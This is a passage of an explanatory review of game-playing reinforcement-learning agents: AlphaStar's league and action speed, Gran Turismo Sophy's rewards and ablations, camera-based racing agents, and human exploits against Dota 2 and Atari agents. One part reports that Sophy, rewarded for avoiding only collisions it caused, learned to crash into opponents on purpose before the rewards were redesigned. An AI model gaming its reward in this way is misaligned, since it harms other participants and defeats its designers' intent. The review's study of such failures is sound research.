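Part of this difference is because there were more exploiters. The rate at which the league saved copies implies roughly 250 main agents, which can form about 2.6 million trios. About one in 13,000 of these trios is a cycle, compared with about one in 40 of the trios that include an exploiter. The main agents are therefore close to a simple ranking where newer ones beat older ones. Exploiters often win by countering one particular opponent and lose to others.

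Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, used the same table to ask how the number of competing styles changes with skill. They sorted the agents into layers by a procedure called Nash clustering:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the table. This is a mixture of agents that no other agent can beat on average.
2. Put every agent that appears in the mixture into the first layer.
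3. Remove those agents and repeat with the rest until none are left.

If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, the first layer is A, B and C, and the second is D alone. A large layer means that many styles counter each other at about the same level of skill. In AlphaStar's league, as in the small board games the team analysed, the layers were small at the top and bottom and large in the middle, so they look like a spinning top when drawn one above another.

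In an appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues warn against concluding from their table that StarCraft has many workable styles at moderate skill and only a few at the highest level. The table describes the game as AlphaStar's population played it, not necessarily StarCraft II itself. For each board game, they had chosen about 1,000 players across a wide range of skill, including some that tried to lose. The StarCraft agents came from a training process in which each new agent learned to beat earlier ones. The earliest agents could not learn defences against later ones, so they lose to nearly everyone, much as players trying to lose would. This narrows the bottom of the spinning top. If weak strategies were sampled more evenly, the researchers would expect a cone with a wide base.

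The many cycles in the middle have a similar origin. They appeared as exploiters joined the league, so a league with fewer exploiters might have produced a different shape from the same game.

The team also proved that StarCraft contains a cycle of at least 2^36,000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In ten minutes, at 60 actions a second, each player could use harmless movements to send 36,000 yes-or-no signals. Two players could identify themselves this way, look up in a prearranged table which of them should win, and play accordingly. The table can assign winners in any pattern, including such a cycle. No sensible player would use any of these strategies, so the proof doesn't show how many useful styles StarCraft has.

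### What happened in a smaller league

*TStarBot-X*, by Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), gives direct evidence that the strategies an agent finds depend on its league. The Tencent team built an agent for the Zerg race and published its code and trained network. They first copied AlphaStar's method, using one main agent and four exploiters. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate.

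The copy kept improving, but its range of strategies became very narrow. In several repeated runs, the main agent settled within days on an early attack with either Zerglings or Roaches, both cheap ground units. The other agents in the league also built few kinds of units. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents had explored too little.

To increase the variety, the team divided the human replays by the units or strategies that appeared in them and trained a separate network to imitate each group. New exploiters started from these networks and produced a much wider range of units and strategies. The team also taught the main agent some of the game's basic logic directly, such as which building a unit requires, and changed the learning algorithm late in training. After 57 days, the agent won all 24 games against two players from the Master league, the one below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12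 against two Grandmasters.

In this league, variety had to come from human replays and from people's choice of how to divide them. The small league dropped almost every strategy except two early attacks, and most of what it dropped was useful, so it is hard to treat a strategy's disappearance from a league as evidence that the strategy is bad.

### Whether speed explains the wins

The dispute over AlphaStar's speed began with the January 2019 version, which beat MaNa and Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 each. That agent played only Protoss, on one map, and could see everything in its units' range without moving a camera. DeepMind reported that it averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional, and reacted after 350 milliseconds on average. DeepMind concluded that the agent won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions.

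However, averages don't show when the actions happen. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) looked at the fastest five-second bursts in AlphaStar's games against MaNa and in 15 games between professionals. In one game, MaNa's fastest burst reached a rate of 615 actions per minute, compared with 495 for AlphaStar. But MaNa's burst came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and a building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when almost every action was a precise command.

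In combat, the professionals' bursts were usually between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar exceeded 400 in 14 bursts and 500 in six. Its slowest win against MaNa still included a burst of almost 500, whereas one professional won a game without exceeding 215 in combat. Korzekwa judged by eye which bursts were combat and says he is no expert, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the difference is large enough that the January wins are poor evidence of better strategy. DeepMind also clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

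The October version used a camera and was limited to 22 actions per five seconds. That limit is looser than it sounds because, according to DeepMind, one such action can count as up to three on the game's own counter. The actual speeds are more informative, and Vinyals and colleagues report them for AlphaStar and for people on Battle.net as effective actions per minute, which leave out repeated clicks that change nothing.

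| Race | Average, AlphaStar | Average, people | 99.9th percentile, AlphaStar | 99.9th percentile, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar was slightly faster than people on average and considerably slower at its peaks, the opposite of what critics had described. However, Korzekwa shows that people can raise their peak speed by holding down a key to produce many units at once.

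Liu studied 90 replays of the October version and argues that the comparison was still unfair. He excludes camera movements, which make up a larger share of people's actions, and calculates that the Protoss agent made 58% more effective actions per minute than its opponents. This calculation is doubtful because, according to DeepMind, the game's action counter already excludes camera movements. If the same is true of the count of effective actions, Liu subtracted movements that were never included, and the gap in his data is only 18%.

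Liu's points about precision are stronger. AlphaStar specifies units directly, so it never clicks on the wrong one in a crowd and doesn't have to move a mouse between a unit and its target. It can also select its own units anywhere on the map, even outside the camera's view. From the replays, Liu judges that AlphaStar can risk some of its most aggressive tactics only because its control is so exact. If so, these tactics fail the third test for a new strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge the extra abilities but say that the agent doesn't seem to exploit them, because it learned from people who lacked them. Both sides base their claims on watching games, and neither measured how much precision contributes.

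An ablation tests the effect of speed more directly. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents in the simplified setting under different limits on their actions.

| Limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

The agent lost only 4 points when the researchers halved its allowed speed, and it got worse when they removed the limit. They had not expected this, and suggest that a faster agent spends more of its training on refining control and less on learning varied strategies. On this evidence, the October version's strength does not depend on its full allowance of actions. However, the opponents were other agents, and the slower versions still had perfect aim. In a similar test, researchers could make AlphaStar's clicks miss as often as a professional's, train it again, and see which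 strategies it still uses.

### Turning records of play into rules

Watching replays one at a time is slow, and two viewers may see different strategies in the same game. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that sorts many games into groups and generates a rule for each group.

The method first turns each game into a sequence of yes/no facts, such as whether the enemy has aircraft or whether the agent's units are retreating. It then converts the sequence into a list of numbers, so that games of different lengths can be compared. For facts about the situation, the numbers record how often each fact was true, with more weight on earlier moments. For the agent's actions, they record which actions tend to follow which. Each time action *u* happens at step *l* and action *v* at a later step *m*, the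 pair contributes

e^(−κ × (m − l))

where κ sets how quickly the connection fades, and the method averages these contributions. Suppose κ is 1 and an agent retreats at step 2 and attacks at steps 3 and 5. The score for "retreat, then attack" is the average of e^(−1) and e^(−3), or about 0.21. The score for "attack, then retreat" is 0. A simple count of attacks and retreats would miss this difference in order.

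A clustering algorithm then groups games with similar numbers and chooses the number of groups that gives the clearest separation. Finally, the method searches for a rule that describes each group in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Its basic operators are X ("at the next step"), F ("at some future step"), G ("at every step") and U ("until"). An invented rule might read

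G( enemy reinforcements arrive ⇒ F( units retreat ) )

which means that whenever enemy reinforcements arrive, the units retreat at some later point.

Sequeira and colleagues tried the method on StarCraft II battles in which an agent had to capture an enemy command centre. The battles differed in the forces on each side, secondary objectives, barriers and the random arrival of reinforcements. They tested two agents, one that followed hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. They report that the method's groups corresponded to distinct strategies and that its rules captured important parts of the behaviour in each group.

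The method cannot find a strategy that depends on something the researchers did not record, because its rules can mention only recorded facts. The rules also describe what an agent does without showing what causes it. Finding the cause behind a rule about reinforcements, for example, would require a controlled experiment like those used to test saliency maps in Atari. The test battles are also much simpler than a full game, with no economy to build.

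Researchers could apply the same approach to AlphaStar's public replays and human replays together, with build orders and attacks among the recorded facts. A group made up almost entirely of AlphaStar's wins would be a good candidate for a new strategy, and the group's rule would give human players something specific to try.

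## Gran Turismo: what was designed in and what was learned

AlphaStar began by copying human games, so it is hard to say which of its strategies came from people. Gran Turismo Sophy did not copy human driving, but its designers influenced it by choosing what it could sense, what earned a reward and what it practised, and they published most of these choices. This makes it easier to separate the knowledge they supplied from what Sophy learned by driving.

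### What the designers supplied

Sophy gets the track ahead from a stored map, as 60 points along each edge and 60 along the centre line. It also receives the positions and movements of nearby cars, the slip angle of each tyre, and a number that indicates whether it is in a slipstream, the low-drag air behind a moving car. Human drivers judge most of this by eye and need a mirror to see behind them. But they can see the kerbs and the ground beyond the track's edges, which Sophy detects only by driving on them. They can also change gear and adjust the traction control, which Sophy cannot.

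The reward is a weighted sum of eight terms that Wurman and colleagues tuned by hand:

| Term | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, except while off the track |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, or lost to them |
| Leaving the track | Penalty that grows with time off the track and with speed |
| Touching a wall | Penalty that grows with contact time and with speed |
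| Tyre slip | Penalty for tyres sliding away from the direction they point |
| Any collision | Fixed penalty, whoever caused it |
| Rear-ending | Penalty that grows with the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision | Extra fixed penalty, used on one track only |

Progress alone did not teach Sophy to win. If an opponent was fast enough, the agent could earn plenty of reward by following it and avoiding the risk of a crash. The designers therefore added the passing term. If *d* is the distance in metres by which an opponent is ahead (negative if it is behind), and *d′* is the same distance a tenth of a second later, the term is

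passing reward = sum over nearby opponents of (d − d′)

"Nearby" means at most 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. Sophy earns 60 points, before weighting, for moving from 40 metres behind an opponent to 20 metres in front, and loses 60 for falling back the same distance. It therefore can't collect points by passing the same car repeatedly.

Sportsmanship was harder to put into numbers, because human stewards judge collisions in context. The designers tried to penalise only the collisions that were Sophy's fault, but the more precisely they defined fault, the more aggressively the agents drove. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that a week before the first match against people, tests showed Sophy crashing into opponents on purpose. The team redesigned the rewards and trained new agents within the week. For the final races, they penalised every collision, regardless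 of fault.

The designers also chose what Sophy practised. A retired competitive driver helped them identify the situations most likely to decide a race on each track. For the Circuit de la Sarthe (Le Mans), these were the crowded start, the slipstream pass and the final chicane (a tight series of bends). Sophy practised them throughout training, alongside ordinary driving with zero to seven opponents nearby. If it lost control during a test, it also practised the moments leading up to the mistake.

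Even the final agent was chosen partly by human judgement. The team saved thousands of versions and ranked them with automatic tests, then a committee and later test drivers assessed the best ones. For the October race on Sarthe, the team used one version for the first 2,100 metres, because it started well, and a slightly more competitive one after that.

### What Sophy learned

Sophy learned for itself where to brake and which line to take through a corner. It learned to get round a track within a few hours and was faster than 95% of players in the reference data within a day or two. It then trained for at least nine more days, gaining tenths of a second, and accumulated more than 45,000 hours of driving.

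In July 2021, three leading drivers each tried to beat Sophy's lap time on one track. They could watch a "ghost" of its lap as they drove.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap (s) | Sophy's lap (s) | Gap (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

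On Seaside and Sarthe, each of 100 laps by Sophy was faster than the best lap by any of the thousands of players on record. On Maggiore, its average lap was about as fast as the best human lap.

On his best lap, Fraga lost time to Sophy in the corners. In most of the hardest ones, he braked later and briefly caught up, but he then had to brake for longer and came out more slowly. Sophy can't brake harder than a person, so its advantage comes from when it brakes and how much speed it carries through the corner. Several of the drivers said they had learned from its lines.

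Fast reactions might explain some of this, since Sophy responds within about 30 milliseconds and athletes typically need 200 to 250. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained new agents that received information 100, 200 or 250 milliseconds late. All three still beat the best human lap on Maggiore. The researchers did not report the same test for races, where a driver has to respond to other cars.

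In races, Sophy passed opponents in corners, used their slipstream, blocked cars behind it and made emergency manoeuvres. In one corner at Maggiore, two human drivers protected the inside line, and two copies of Sophy passed both of them on two different paths. Neither path matched the line Sophy took when driving alone. In 100 races between two versions of Sophy, passes also took place on many parts of the Sarthe track. The agent had evidently learned to vary its racing line and to overtake in many places.

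Sophy did not learn when to delay an overtake. It takes the first chance to pass on a straight, even if this leaves the opponent enough room to use the slipstream and pass back. It also fights to overtake a car that is about to serve a penalty, instead of waiting for that car to slow down.

The design may account for part of this weakness. The published inputs don't include other cars' penalties, so Sophy couldn't learn to wait for those penalties. Its discount factor is 0.9896 per tenth of a second, which gives a horizon of about ten seconds by the formula used for OpenAI Five. A reward half a minute away counts for 4% of its value. Nobody has reported whether Sophy would race more patiently with a longer horizon and penalty information.

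### The exposure problem

Some skills are difficult to learn because the chance to practise them depends on other drivers. Wurman and colleagues call this the exposure problem. In a slingshot pass, for example, a car gains speed in an opponent's slipstream on a long straight, then swings out and overtakes. The opportunity may come only a few times in a race, or never. If the opponent in training always drives on the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a person can block it by driving on the left.

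The designers created opportunities to pass by placing Sophy behind another car on a straight and using a simple controller to keep that car on a chosen path, sometimes on the left. They varied the starting positions and speeds so that Sophy couldn't memorise one manoeuvre. Sophy learned how to carry out the pass from these staged situations.

Racing only against copies of itself also left Sophy unprepared for drivers who brake at different points. A person may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent trained only against itself then runs into the car in front and receives a penalty. In chess or Go, an opponent's poor move can only help the other player, but in racing it can get the other driver penalised. The designers therefore trained Sophy against a mix of its earlier versions and the game's slower built-in drivers.

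The range of opponents also limited what Sophy could exploit. Human drivers have blind spots, but Sophy's practice opponents all had full information about the cars around them, so it never learned to hide where a person couldn't see it.

### Two matches and many changes

The human team won the first team match, on 2 July 2021, by 86 points to 70. Sophy finished first in two of the three races but did badly on Sarthe, which counted double. In the rematch on 21 October, Sophy won 104–52 and took the top two places in every race.

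Between the two matches, the team changed the training, enlarged the network, adjusted the inputs and rewards, and improved the mix of opponents. The two scores show that together these changes worked, but not which of them mattered. To find out, Wurman and colleagues ran ablations, training new agents with one part of the design altered. They averaged the time-trial results over five training runs and tested racing agents in matches between teams of four.

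| Change to the design | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard learning algorithm instead of Sophy's | No longer faster than the best human on Maggiore |
| Track described by walls and curvature instead of points | Slower laps |
| No penalty for leaving the track | Slower laps, and far fewer completed within the limits |
| No passing reward | Lower team score |
| No slipstream exercises | Lower team score and a less reliable slipstream pass |
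| Practice only against the built-in drivers | Too aggressive |
| Practice against aggressive opponents | Less competitive |
| Some or all collision penalties removed | Much more aggressive, and unacceptable to stewards |

Sophy's algorithm, QR-SAC, differs from the standard version mainly in that its value function estimates 32 points in the range of an action's possible future rewards, rather than the average. It can therefore represent a late-braking move that usually gains time but sometimes ends in a crash.

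Sophy's slipstream skill also fluctuated during training, even with the full design. Sophy learned from a store of recent driving, and it got worse at a skill when the store happened to contain few examples of that skill. The designers therefore kept a separate store for each kind of exercise and drew a fixed share of the training examples from each.

These ablations are good evidence about what the training needs, but much weaker evidence about how the finished network works, because each one produces a different network. Sophy might begin a slingshot pass because its slipstream input is high, or because the gap to the car in front is closing quickly. An agent trained without the slipstream exercises would probably pass less well in either case. An experimenter could test which signal Sophy uses by setting the slipstream input to zero in the trained agent and checking whether it still pulls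 out at the same moment.

### SHAP and the missing probe

Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024) describes one analysis of how a trained version of Sophy uses its inputs. This later agent, for Gran Turismo 7, can drive more than 300 cars. The researcher Patrick MacAlpine explains that the team had about 50 facts about each car, such as its weight, horsepower and length, and used SHAP to decide which to give the policy.

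SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides responsibility for a network's output among its inputs. It starts from the output for an average car and reveals one fact at a time. A fact's score is the change in output when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order. In an invented example, a policy chooses how hard to brake at one point on the track:

| Facts revealed | Braking |
|---|---|
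| None | 50% |
| Drivetrain only | 30% |
| Weight only | 45% |
| Both | 20% |

The drivetrain determines which wheels the engine drives. Revealing it lowers braking by 20 points if it comes first and by 25 if it comes second, so its score is the average, −22.5. Revealing the weight lowers braking by 5 points if it comes first and by 10 if it comes second, so its score is −7.5. The two scores add up to the full change of −30. With 50 facts there are about 10^15 combinations, so SHAP estimates the scores from a sample.

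MacAlpine reports that the drivetrain was one of the most important features. A car's dry weight, its weight without fluids, was a poor predictor of how the car behaves in a race. Sony AI's 2026 history repeats this finding but adds no measurements. Neither account gives the scores, the number of situations tested, or whether the output was steering, braking or both.

A high SHAP score would mean that changing the drivetrain input changes what Sophy does, which is evidence that the policy uses the input and doesn't just encode it. However, heavy cars also tend to differ from light ones in power and size, and SHAP can split credit between related inputs or assign one input's credit to another. A low score for dry weight might mean only that the policy gets the same information from other inputs. SHAP also examines only the network's inputs and outputs, so it can't show whether Sophy combines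 these facts into something like an estimate of how much grip is left.

No published study appears to probe Sophy's network directly, either by reading facts from its internal activity or by altering that activity. Limited access may be one reason. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which uses Gran Turismo 7 to study reward design, notes that the game's code is proprietary. When Sophy was published, only a few universities and research centres outside Sony had access to the interface that lets an agent drive. An obvious first probe would test whether, before the car starts to brake, the network encodes the speed at which it will exit the next corner.

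### Driving from a camera

Two later agents show how much Sophy's skill depends on its exact map and knowledge of other cars. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which drives with no other cars on the track. It receives a 64 × 64 pixel view from the car and 17 numbers that a real car could measure, such as its speed and steering angle. The researchers compared it with more than 130,000 players on each of three tracks. It beat the fastest player in 94.0% of its laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and 100% at Spa. It was about as fast as a version of Sophy trained for the same tracks.

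The game waited for the agent to choose each action in these tests. When the game ran in real time at Monza, the agent still beat the fastest player in 69.3% of laps.

An agent therefore doesn't need a map while driving to set superhuman lap times, but the designers still used the map in training. The agent's value function, or critic, is a separate network that helps train the policy and isn't used afterwards. Vasco and colleagues gave the critic the points along the track that they withheld from the policy. When they gave it only the camera image instead, the agents were much slower and one of the five training runs failed. Showing the critic more of the map didn't always help, since agents trained with a critic given the next four seconds of track were slightly faster than those whose critic was given six.

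The agent took lines close to the kerbs, unlike the fastest human drivers. In one chicane at Monza it gained 0.24 seconds on the fastest human by slowing down only about a sixth as much as the human did. Its lines mostly resembled Sophy's, but it lost time to Sophy in corners. The researchers suggest that Sophy approaches corners at a better speed because it knows their exact shape in advance.

The team also made saliency maps for steering, which highlighted distant features such as the tree line on straights and the nearby kerbs in chicanes. To test the maps, the team blacked out pixels while the agent drove. The agent could complete laps with 10% of pixels blacked out at random, but it drove much worse without the highlighted pixels, which made up at most 5% of the picture. Most saliency maps for Atari agents have weaker support than this.

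The maps also highlighted the rear-view mirror, although there was no other car on the track. New agents trained without the mirror still beat the best human lap, so Vasco and colleagues conclude that attention to it is a by-product of training. But this shows only that an agent can learn to be fast without the mirror. The original agent may still have used it, perhaps to work out where it was on the track. Blacking out the mirror without retraining would test this.

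### Seeing which way an opponent points

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to races. The agent's hidden state stores information about cars that leave its view, and again only the critic receives the exact positions of the track and opponents. The agent started last in a field of 20 and raced four laps against the game's built-in drivers. The researchers compared its winning margin with those of Sophy and a former world champion under the same conditions. The agent did not race against people, so "champion-level" refers to how well it beat the built-in drivers.

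At Spa, the agent matched Sophy and did better than the champion. At Sarthe, it beat most of the champion's results but spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion or Sophy did. In Tokyo, it had the largest winning margin.

Lee and colleagues think the Tokyo result probably comes from seeing which way opponents are pointing. Sophy receives each opponent as a moving point, with no length, width or orientation. But a car at a given position can leave a different gap when it is turned across the road than when it is straight. Tokyo's track is narrow and has walls instead of run-off areas, so slightly misjudging a gap can cause a crash. The advantage disappears at Spa, which is wider.

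This explanation fits the pattern across tracks, but the team did not test it, although Sony AI's 2026 history states it as fact. The vision agent also had a memory, which Sophy lacked, and was trained differently. The version of Sophy in the comparison had practised only against built-in drivers, not against a mix of opponents as the 2021 agent had. Retraining Sophy with each opponent's direction added to its inputs would test the explanation.

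The vision agent needed memory. It did noticeably worse with a hidden state a quarter of the size, and without one it couldn't overtake a single car. It also usually failed to finish first when its critic had only the camera's view, so the exact positions that the designers removed from the policy's input were still important for training it.

### How much depends on the hand-made rewards

Sophy's rewards took experts years to refine, but a language model can now write rewards that work about as well. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for rewards that would make an agent win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport. In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions in code, and the team trained agents on five of them. A second model compared the agents' driving in pairs and chose the best agent. A researcher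 then commented on that agent, and the team included the comments in the next request. After four rounds, the team trained a final agent for longer.

They repeated the whole process ten times and tested each final agent against 19 built-in drivers. An agent was valid only if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents.

| Method | Valid agents | Better average finish than Sophy |
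|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The written rewards remained fairly different from Sophy's even after the researchers adjusted the weights to match Sophy's as closely as possible. Rewards that were more like Sophy's did not produce clearly better agents (the correlation between similarity and finishing place was −0.18). Sophy's reward is therefore one of several that lead to fast, fairly clean racing.

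People still contributed a good deal. Without their comments, most agents broke the limits on collisions or leaving the track. The learning algorithm and its settings came from Sony. The researchers had also carefully named and explained the game's variables for the language model. The experiment used only one car and one track.

Sony's designers have kept changing the reward when they disliked what Sophy learned. Members of the team told Digital Trends that Sophy used all the track and sometimes put two tyres on the grass, which was legal. The game's makers wanted it to set a better example, so the team trained it to stay within the lines. Another experiment encouraged different kinds of tyre slip, and Sophy unexpectedly learned to drift and spin in full circles while still moving along the track. According to Sony AI, the team later trained this behaviour deliberately.

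A newer version lets the player make some of these choices after training. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, divide the reward into a fixed part for racing and an adjustable part for style:

reward = racing reward + θ₁ × style reward 1 + θ₂ × style reward 2 + …

Each θ sets how strongly to encourage one style. The agent receives these values as inputs and practises with many combinations, so a single network learns a range of behaviours. In Gran Turismo, the styles are overtaking, defending, saving tyres, saving fuel and aggressiveness. Aggressiveness works differently, by changing the size of a penalty zone around other cars.

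At the strongest settings, saving tyres or fuel let the agent drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but made each lap 2 to 3 seconds slower. Reversing the tyre setting, so that the agent was rewarded for wear, made it drift. The agent learned for itself where on the track to save fuel and how to slide the car. MacAlpine explains in GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption* that the team first had to change the design by adding inputs for tyre wear and fuel. The agent doesn't choose its own settings, so the player still has to decide whether a later pit stop is worth the slower laps.

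## Where the agents' skill breaks down

After racing only copies of itself, Sophy collided with human drivers who braked slightly early. Failures like this are evidence of what an agent has learned. In Pong, for example, a player has to put the paddle where the ball will arrive, whether or not the opponent is moving. An agent that has learned this should still return the ball when the opponent stands still. If it misses, its skill depended on the opponent's movement, even if it had scored well before.

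This reasoning works only if the change doesn't make the game harder. The altered screen should also look fairly ordinary, because a very unfamiliar picture might cause errors even in a network that has learned the right rule. Researchers can make such changes themselves in Atari games, but in Dota 2 and StarCraft II most of the evidence comes from human opponents who looked for situations the agents had not practised.

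### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a bot for one-on-one matches, which a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. In August 2017, during the world championship known as The International, the bot beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable. As OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes, the company also invited players at the event to beat the bot by any means they could. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit:

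- **Leading the soldiers away.** A player attracted the bot's computer-controlled soldiers just as they appeared, and repeated this until dozens were chasing the player around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell.
- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, made the player's hero much faster than the bot's at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then needed only one more.
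- **Attacking at once.** Several players killed the bot at the very beginning by landing three to five damaging spells in a short time.

The third exploit took a lot of skill, so it is weak evidence of a gap in what the bot had learned. The first is stronger evidence, because the bot could win fights against the best players in the world but could not counter a slow, obvious threat to its tower. One player also tried to distract the bot with couriers, the animals that carry items to heroes, but this failed.

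The professional player Pajkatt had found another weakness earlier that week. He lost his series against the bot 2–1, but won a game by buying a Magic Wand, a healing item, unusually early. He baited the bot into a fight it seemed likely to win, then healed himself and won. OpenAI says the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never faced an early wand. It had trained with only a few dozen sets of items that OpenAI had approved, and Pajkatt's set was not among them.

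Pajkatt beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot with a combination of items that the bot's practice had left out. OpenAI added those items to the list used in training and continued training. Two days later, the newest version was losing a lot of health at the start of each game because it was baiting other copies of the bot into attacking, though this looked like a fault at first. After more self-play, the bot also learned to counter the trick.

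### The games OpenAI Five lost

OpenAI Five lost two matches against professionals at The International in 2018. The Wire's *DotA Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* notes that its five heroes seemed to avoid splitting up, although the map is so large that a team has to spread out to keep an advantage. OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* rejects a late change to the courier rules as an explanation for the losses, and calls for more training, bug fixes and the removal of the remaining hand-written logic.

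The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG in 2019 was trained with eight times as much compute as the 2018 version and won 99.9% of its games against it. OpenAI notes that these games used the newer rules, which favoured the newer agent. Beating an older version also doesn't rule out weaknesses that neither version can exploit. OpenAI opened the agent to the public partly to find out whether people could beat it reliably.

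OpenAI's Dota 2 agent lost only 42 public games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of them, and that three other teams each won three in a row. At the average rate of about one win per 100 finished games, a team would need roughly 1,000 games to win ten, so the team with ten wins was either far stronger than most or had found a method it could repeat. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* says that two teams seemed to have worked out the best strategy.

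The first winners, the Thai professional team Alpha Red, took 45 minutes and made 34 kills to the agent's 24, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. This lead suggests that they won fights instead of avoiding the agent. If the repeat winners won by attacking distant towers at the same time, for example, they may have exploited the agent's tendency to keep its heroes together, which observers had noticed in 2018. If they simply fought better, their wins would show only that the agent could be beaten.

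The low number of losses is also only moderate evidence that weaknesses are rare, because few players had time to find a weakness and practise using it. GamesBeat's *OpenAI Dota* reports that people played against the agent for an average of two and a half hours, which is enough for only a few matches.

### AlphaStar's live defeat

In AlphaStar's early wins over TLO and MaNa, the players faced a different agent in every game, so a weakness they noticed in one game might be missing in the next. Many of these agents relied on Stalkers, units that can shoot from a distance and teleport a short way. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher who wrote about the matches, says Stalkers can normally be countered with Immortals, which are slower and tougher. AlphaStar overcame this counter by controlling its Stalkers with exceptional precision. In the fourth game against MaNa, its Stalkers gradually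 destroyed all his Immortals.

MaNa won the live game that followed, in January 2019. He scouted carefully and built a strong army of Immortals. He also used a Warp Prism, a flying transport, to drop Immortals into AlphaStar's base. The agent got stuck responding to these raids, and MaNa's army then defeated its Stalkers.

The agent in this game was new and, unlike the earlier ones, had to move a camera to see the map. DeepMind had rated it almost as strong as the earlier ones, but based that rating on games against other agents, which may never have raided it this way. The defeat could be due to the camera, a gap in the agent's practice, or what MaNa had learned from his five losses. A single game can't separate these explanations, but MaNa could have tested them by trying the same raids against the earlier agents.

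The later Grandmaster version of AlphaStar played anonymously, which made its ranking fairer but also kept opponents from studying the agent and returning with a plan. Its rank therefore measures how well it did against unprepared players, and is weaker evidence of how it would do against people who knew its habits, as the two games testers knew those of the Capture the Flag agents after charting the agents' routes.

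### One changed line in Amidar

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied Amidar, a maze game in which the player earns points the first time they cross each line of the maze. They divided the game's situations into three groups: those the agent meets in its own play, those it could reach by playing differently, and those that are valid under the rules but unreachable from the normal start. An agent could do well in the first group by memorising a route. It is least able to rely on memory in the third group, because it can't have seen those situations in training.

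The team rebuilt the game to create such situations. In one example, they marked one line as already crossed at the start. The agent had slightly less to do, but its reward fell to about a tenth of the usual amount. Marking up to four lines or starting the player somewhere else had the worst effects overall. The agent mostly stood still and often died without crossing any lines.

To check that the altered games were still playable, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each of them. These agents reached 77% of the normal reward with lines already crossed and 90% with new starting positions, so the changes explain little of the collapse. A third test, in which the team removed some of the enemies, is harder to interpret because even an agent trained for that change reached only 14%.

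The original agent's value function also failed in the altered games, where it consistently overestimated the reward the agent would earn. In ordinary play, its errors were small and roughly balanced between overestimates and underestimates.

### Following the paddle instead of the ball

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built a Pong agent that receives a list of objects and chooses its moves with a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests that people can read to see what the agent has learned. The tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball.

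This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a short delay. In a sample of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The decision-tree agent had averaged 17.2 points out of a possible 21, and a standard image-based agent 16.4. Both fell to the level of random play, which scores about −20.7. Saliency maps had not revealed this weakness, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the team retrained the decision-tree agent without the opponent in its inputs, it scored 17.5 and could also play against the invisible opponent. An agent could therefore play well by relying on the ball, but the first one had not learned to do so.

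Hiding a paddle creates a picture that never appears in normal play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested a gentler change to Pong, in which the opponent stayed visible but stood still while the ball travelled towards the agent. A DQN agent's score fell from 19 to −15, while the score of an agent trained with another algorithm, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6. DQN scored much higher in the normal game, but its skill depended far more on the opponent's movements.

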